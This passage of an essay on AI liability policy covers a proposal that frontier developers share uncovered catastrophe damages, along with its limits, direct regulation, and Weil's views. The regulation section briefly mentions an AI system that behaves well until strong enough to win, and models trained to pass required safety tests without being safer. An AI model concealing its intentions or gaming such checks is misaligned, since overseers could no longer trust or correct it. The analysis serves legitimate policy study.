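Another way to increase the money available for damages, proposed in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025), is to make the other leading developers cover whatever a company could not pay after causing a catastrophe. US states already have similar arrangements for insurers, in which the surviving companies pay claims against one that has failed. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, estimated from figures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

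Suppose five developers could each pay $500 billion, and one caused $1 trillion of harm. That developer would pay the first $500 billion, and the other four would pay $125 billion each if they were equally risky. A developer that thought a rival had a 1% chance of causing such a disaster would face an expected loss of $1.25 billion. That would be a good reason to inspect the rival's work, share safety methods with it or press it to delay a release. Developers also know more about one another's technology than most regulators do, and the threat of liability would give them this reason to act even if there had been no smaller accidents.

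Friedman hopes this would slow the race between developers. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has said he held back on AI and humanoid robots for fear of making *Terminator* real, but stopped holding back when he decided others would build them anyway. If Musk had to pay for other companies' disasters, he would have more reason to make them slow down too. Agreements among competitors can raise antitrust problems, so Friedman suggests the law creating the scheme could include an exemption.

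A company might take more risks if its rivals shared the cost. Friedman's main answer to this objection is to make the company use up its own money first, so that it loses as much as it would without the scheme. He would consider exceptions, for example for a company that was close to an important safety discovery or whose assets might otherwise go to a more reckless owner. These exceptions could undo much of this protection, because almost any leading developer could claim to qualify.

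The scheme depends on ordinary liability law, so if courts rarely found the first developer liable, the others would have little to fear. The scheme could also give rivals a reason to help that developer win its case, or to keep quiet about evidence against it. The whole industry could still be judgment-proof. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. The five developers in the example could pay $2.5 trillion, less than a sixth of that, and they could not pay anything after a decisive failure.

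### Direct regulation

A regulator can act even when there is no victim, no insurer and no defendant able to pay. It can require developers to isolate a dangerous model, let inspectors examine it, report failures that hurt nobody, or keep it switched off. The main bills before Congress would let the government block dangerous models. If a system would behave well until it was strong enough to win, the developer's managers, insurers and competitors might all think it was safe. Regulatory power may then be the only way to stop the developer.

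But the regulator would have to disagree with all of them and be right. Friedman points out that developers have more expertise and money than the officials who oversee them, and that a rule can go out of date while an agency is still adopting it. If a law requires safety audits only for models above a certain size, for example, developers may learn to build smaller models that are equally dangerous. Developers can also train a model to pass required tests without making it safer.

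Weil told Filan that he doubted regulators could write rules that reliably made AI safe, but would accept regulation that left liability in place. Courts sometimes decide that a regulatory scheme has replaced people's right to sue, so any new law should include a clause preserving that right. Weil also thinks that no policy short of a ban would prevent a catastrophe if all the evidence anyone could have obtained had suggested the system was safe. He thinks a ban is politically unlikely in the United States and would be extremely difficult to enforce worldwide.

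Regulation would also be harder if governments took over the leading laboratories, which Weil considers possible as AI becomes more powerful. Lawsuits would have little effect on officials who do not pay damages themselves, and regulators would be supervising another part of their own government. For government use, Weil suggests building AI systems that follow the law even when officials tell them not to. Developers would need to make these systems follow rules reliably, and nobody yet knows how to do this with very capable systems.
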